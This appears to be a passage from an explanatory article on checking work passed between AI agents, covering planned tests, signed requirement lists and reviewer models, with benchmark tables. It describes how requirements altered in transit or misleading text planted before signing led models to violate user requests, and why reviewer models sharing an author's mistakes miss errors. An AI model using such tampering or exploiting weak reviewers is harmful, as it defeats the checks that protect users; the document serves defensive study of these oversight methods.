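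One problem is to determine whether some value of x never solves the equation (1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0, whatever the value of a. Solving for a gives a fraction whose denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, and the working agent gave both as answers. But at x = −2 the numerator is also zero, so the original equation holds for every a. A reviewing model that was given only the latest step approved both answers. The planned test had access to the original equation and rejected −2.

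Xu and colleagues compared the planned tests with a general reviewer, a model that received the instructions for each step and decided whether the output satisfied them. The planner was GPT-4.1, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini did the work and the reviewing:

| Benchmark | Correct with general reviewer | Correct with planned tests | Wrong but passed, general reviewer | Wrong but passed, planned tests |
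|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard programming (BigCodeBench-Hard) | 28.4% | 40.5% | 71.6% | 23.0% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 29.0% | 41.2% | 65.4% | 55.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.0% | 93.6% | 12.8% | 6.4% |
| Questions across several articles | 77.6% | 78.2% | 18.8% | 21.2% |

The last two columns appear to be shares of all tasks, since 28.4% and 71.6% add up to 100%. If so, the general reviewer approved every program in the hard programming set, correct or incorrect, so its approval carried no information. The agents had scored the same 28.4% without a reviewer.

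Planned tests cut undetected errors in programming by two-thirds but did much less for Olympiad problems, where 58.8% of final answers were wrong and about 94% of those wrong answers had passed. A high pass rate among wrong answers is expected when a system keeps trying until a test passes, because the remaining errors are mostly ones the test can't detect. The planned tests were also stricter. In hard programming, they rejected a correct result in 21.6% of all tasks, about half of the 40.5% that were correct.

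A Python test can run a program and compare its output with the expected output. Testing a proof or a summary is harder, and a planner that has misunderstood the task may write a test that contains the same misunderstanding, so incorrect work can then pass. All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones would solve many of these problems without help, but the figures still show which mistakes a test written in advance is likely to miss.

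### What a signature on a list can prove

A good test is no use if the requirement it depends on has changed in passing between agents. Chen and colleagues addressed this with a list of requirements that each agent can check for tampering. A coordinating agent copies every requirement word for word from the user's request and pairs it with a rule that a computer can test. Software confirms that each quotation appears in the request and then signs the list.

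A digital signature is a number computed from a text and a secret key. Anyone with the right key can use the signature to confirm that the signer produced the text and that nobody has changed it since. In Chen's system, the receiving software checks the signature against the list of rules it received, and later checks the final decision against every rule. The system allows one attempt to repair a decision that breaks a rule, and stops if that attempt fails.

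Chen and colleagues tried this with three small models on made-up requests about matters such as computer access and payments. They compared it with an ordinary structured handoff, which lists the requirements in a fixed format but does not check the decision against them. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a decision violating the user's request:

| Situation and handoff | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-12b |
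|---|---|---|---|
| No interference, structured | 56.2% | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| No interference, signed and checked | 14.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| Altered on the way, structured | 91.7% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Altered on the way, checked but unsigned | 79.2% | 50.0% | 91.7% |
| Altered on the way, signed and checked | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Misleading text before signing, signed and checked | 37.5% | 63.9% | 97.2% |

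The signature protected against every change made in transit. Without it, the software often checked decisions carefully against the altered list and approved them. However, the altered runs with signatures all stopped without producing a decision.

When nobody interfered, the signed list helped only the weakest of the three models, and much of that benefit came from the model refusing to decide. The other two did slightly worse with it. They usually handled the ordinary list correctly, but they sometimes copied a requirement wrongly when making the signed one, and the software then enforced the wrong rule.

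The last row shows the method's limit most clearly. A misleading line reached the coordinating agent before that agent made the list. Every violation that followed came from a list that was already wrong when the software signed it with a valid signature. A signature proves who signed the list and that it hasn't changed since, but not that its contents are true. Similarly, the right supervisor can sign a permit that is wrong because they misunderstood which valve to close.

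In tests with Qwen3-8B, the experimenters also supplied a correct list themselves, and no violations got through in any condition tested. The remaining risk therefore came from making the list. Chen and colleagues then designed extra checks to run before signing, such as checking whether the list had missed a sentence containing "must". In a replay of the saved runs, these checks blocked all the violations caused by misleading text. But they also blocked 46% of ordinary requests for Qwen3-8B, 11% for gpt-oss-20b and 22% for gemma-4-12b. The checks used word lists drawn from the same misleading texts as the test, so they would probably do worse against new ones.

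### When the reviewer shares the author's mistake

Where no rule or test is available, another model can review the work. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, give a simple formula for what such a review is worth:

effective recall = q(1 − ρ)

Here q is the share of errors the reviewer would catch if its mistakes were independent of the author's, and ρ is the chance that the two share the cause of an error. If q is 0.9 and ρ is 0.5, the effective recall is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45. The nuclear handbook's equation for human checkers has the same form, with ρ as the degree of dependence.

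Suppose an author makes 100 errors. An unrelated reviewer with q = 0.9 would miss 10 of them, while a reviewer with the same q and ρ = 0.5 would miss 55. Raising the second reviewer's q to 1 would still leave 50 errors, and adding an identical reviewer instead would leave between 50 and 51. Reducing ρ to 0.25 while keeping q at 0.9 would leave about 33, so it helps far more than improving the reviewer or adding another of the same kind.

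The author also has to correct the errors the reviewer finds. If it repeats half of the 45 detected errors because it still has the same misunderstanding, about 78 of the original 100 remain.

The value of 0.5 is only an example, and ρ is hard to measure. Anchan and Sen's data provide limited evidence about it. They gave gpt-oss-20b 100 arithmetic problems twice, after 63,000 tokens of unrelated text. Of the 200 attempts, 59 failed because the number was wrong or the answer wasn't in the required form. Both attempts failed on 12 problems, compared with about nine expected if failures were independent. After one failure, the other attempt failed 41% of the time, compared with 29.5% overall. The correlation is about 0.16, but with only 100 problems it could be chance. Some problems may also be harder than others, as some medication errors were for all the nurses.

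Chen and colleagues provide better evidence on reviewing. They gave 61 decisions that violated the user's request to the rule-checking software and to a reviewer running on Qwen3-8B, the same model as the author. The software flagged 78.7% and the reviewer 59.0%. The reviewer also raised many more false alarms on sound decisions. Its 59% recall could mean that it was a weak reviewer whose errors were unrelated to the author's, or a stronger one that shared many of them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

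An author and a reviewer can also make the same error because they read the same text. With gpt-oss-20b, altering an unsigned list in transit led to violations in 83.3% of runs, with or without a reviewing model. The reviewer also received the altered list, so the decision appeared correct. In such cases ρ is close to 1, and a more capable reviewer with the same list would do no better.

Using a model from another company does not necessarily solve this. Misleading text before signing affected all three models in Chen's main tests, which come from different companies. It corrupted the crucial requirement in 62.5% of Qwen3-8B's signed lists and in every list gpt-oss-20b made. If one of these models had reviewed the other's list against the same request, it could easily have accepted the mistake. But none of these experiments gave one model's work to reviewers from several companies, so we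 don't know how much switching companies usually lowers ρ.

Anchan and Sen suggest that a reviewer starting with a fresh context may share fewer errors than a model checking itself at the end of a long task. They present this as plausible but untested. Testing it would mean giving the same work and review instructions to a fresh copy of the model and to the copy that had done the work.

### Reading the database instead of the report

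An agent can often run a check in seconds by querying the database or rerunning a test, while a fitter may need to walk to the valve and a second nurse spends several minutes checking each drug. In Chen's runs without interference, making a list and checking it with software used 1.22 times as many tokens as the ordinary structured handoff, and adding a reviewing model used 1.52 times as many.

This works best where a program can recognise a wrong result. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that software is unusual because programs can test it and errors surface quickly. Checking legal work takes a qualified person's judgement, and a long-term plan may have no known right answer to check it against. Agents that do well in programming may therefore be harder to supervise elsewhere.

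For the customer records, the most reliable arrangement would be to build the restore test into the deletion tool. The tool would restore the archive to a spare machine, compare it with the live database, and delete nothing if they differed. No agent would have to remember the requirement, and a summary could not weaken it. Running the test immediately before deletion, with the records already read-only, would also leave little time for them to change.

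The test has to compare the archive with the live database. A test that only checked that every archived file opens would pass, because the skipped table was never in the archive. An agent that wrote both the copying program and the test could easily use the same incomplete list of tables for both. A second copy of the same model might approve the test for the same reason, but counting the tables in the live database would reveal that one was missing.
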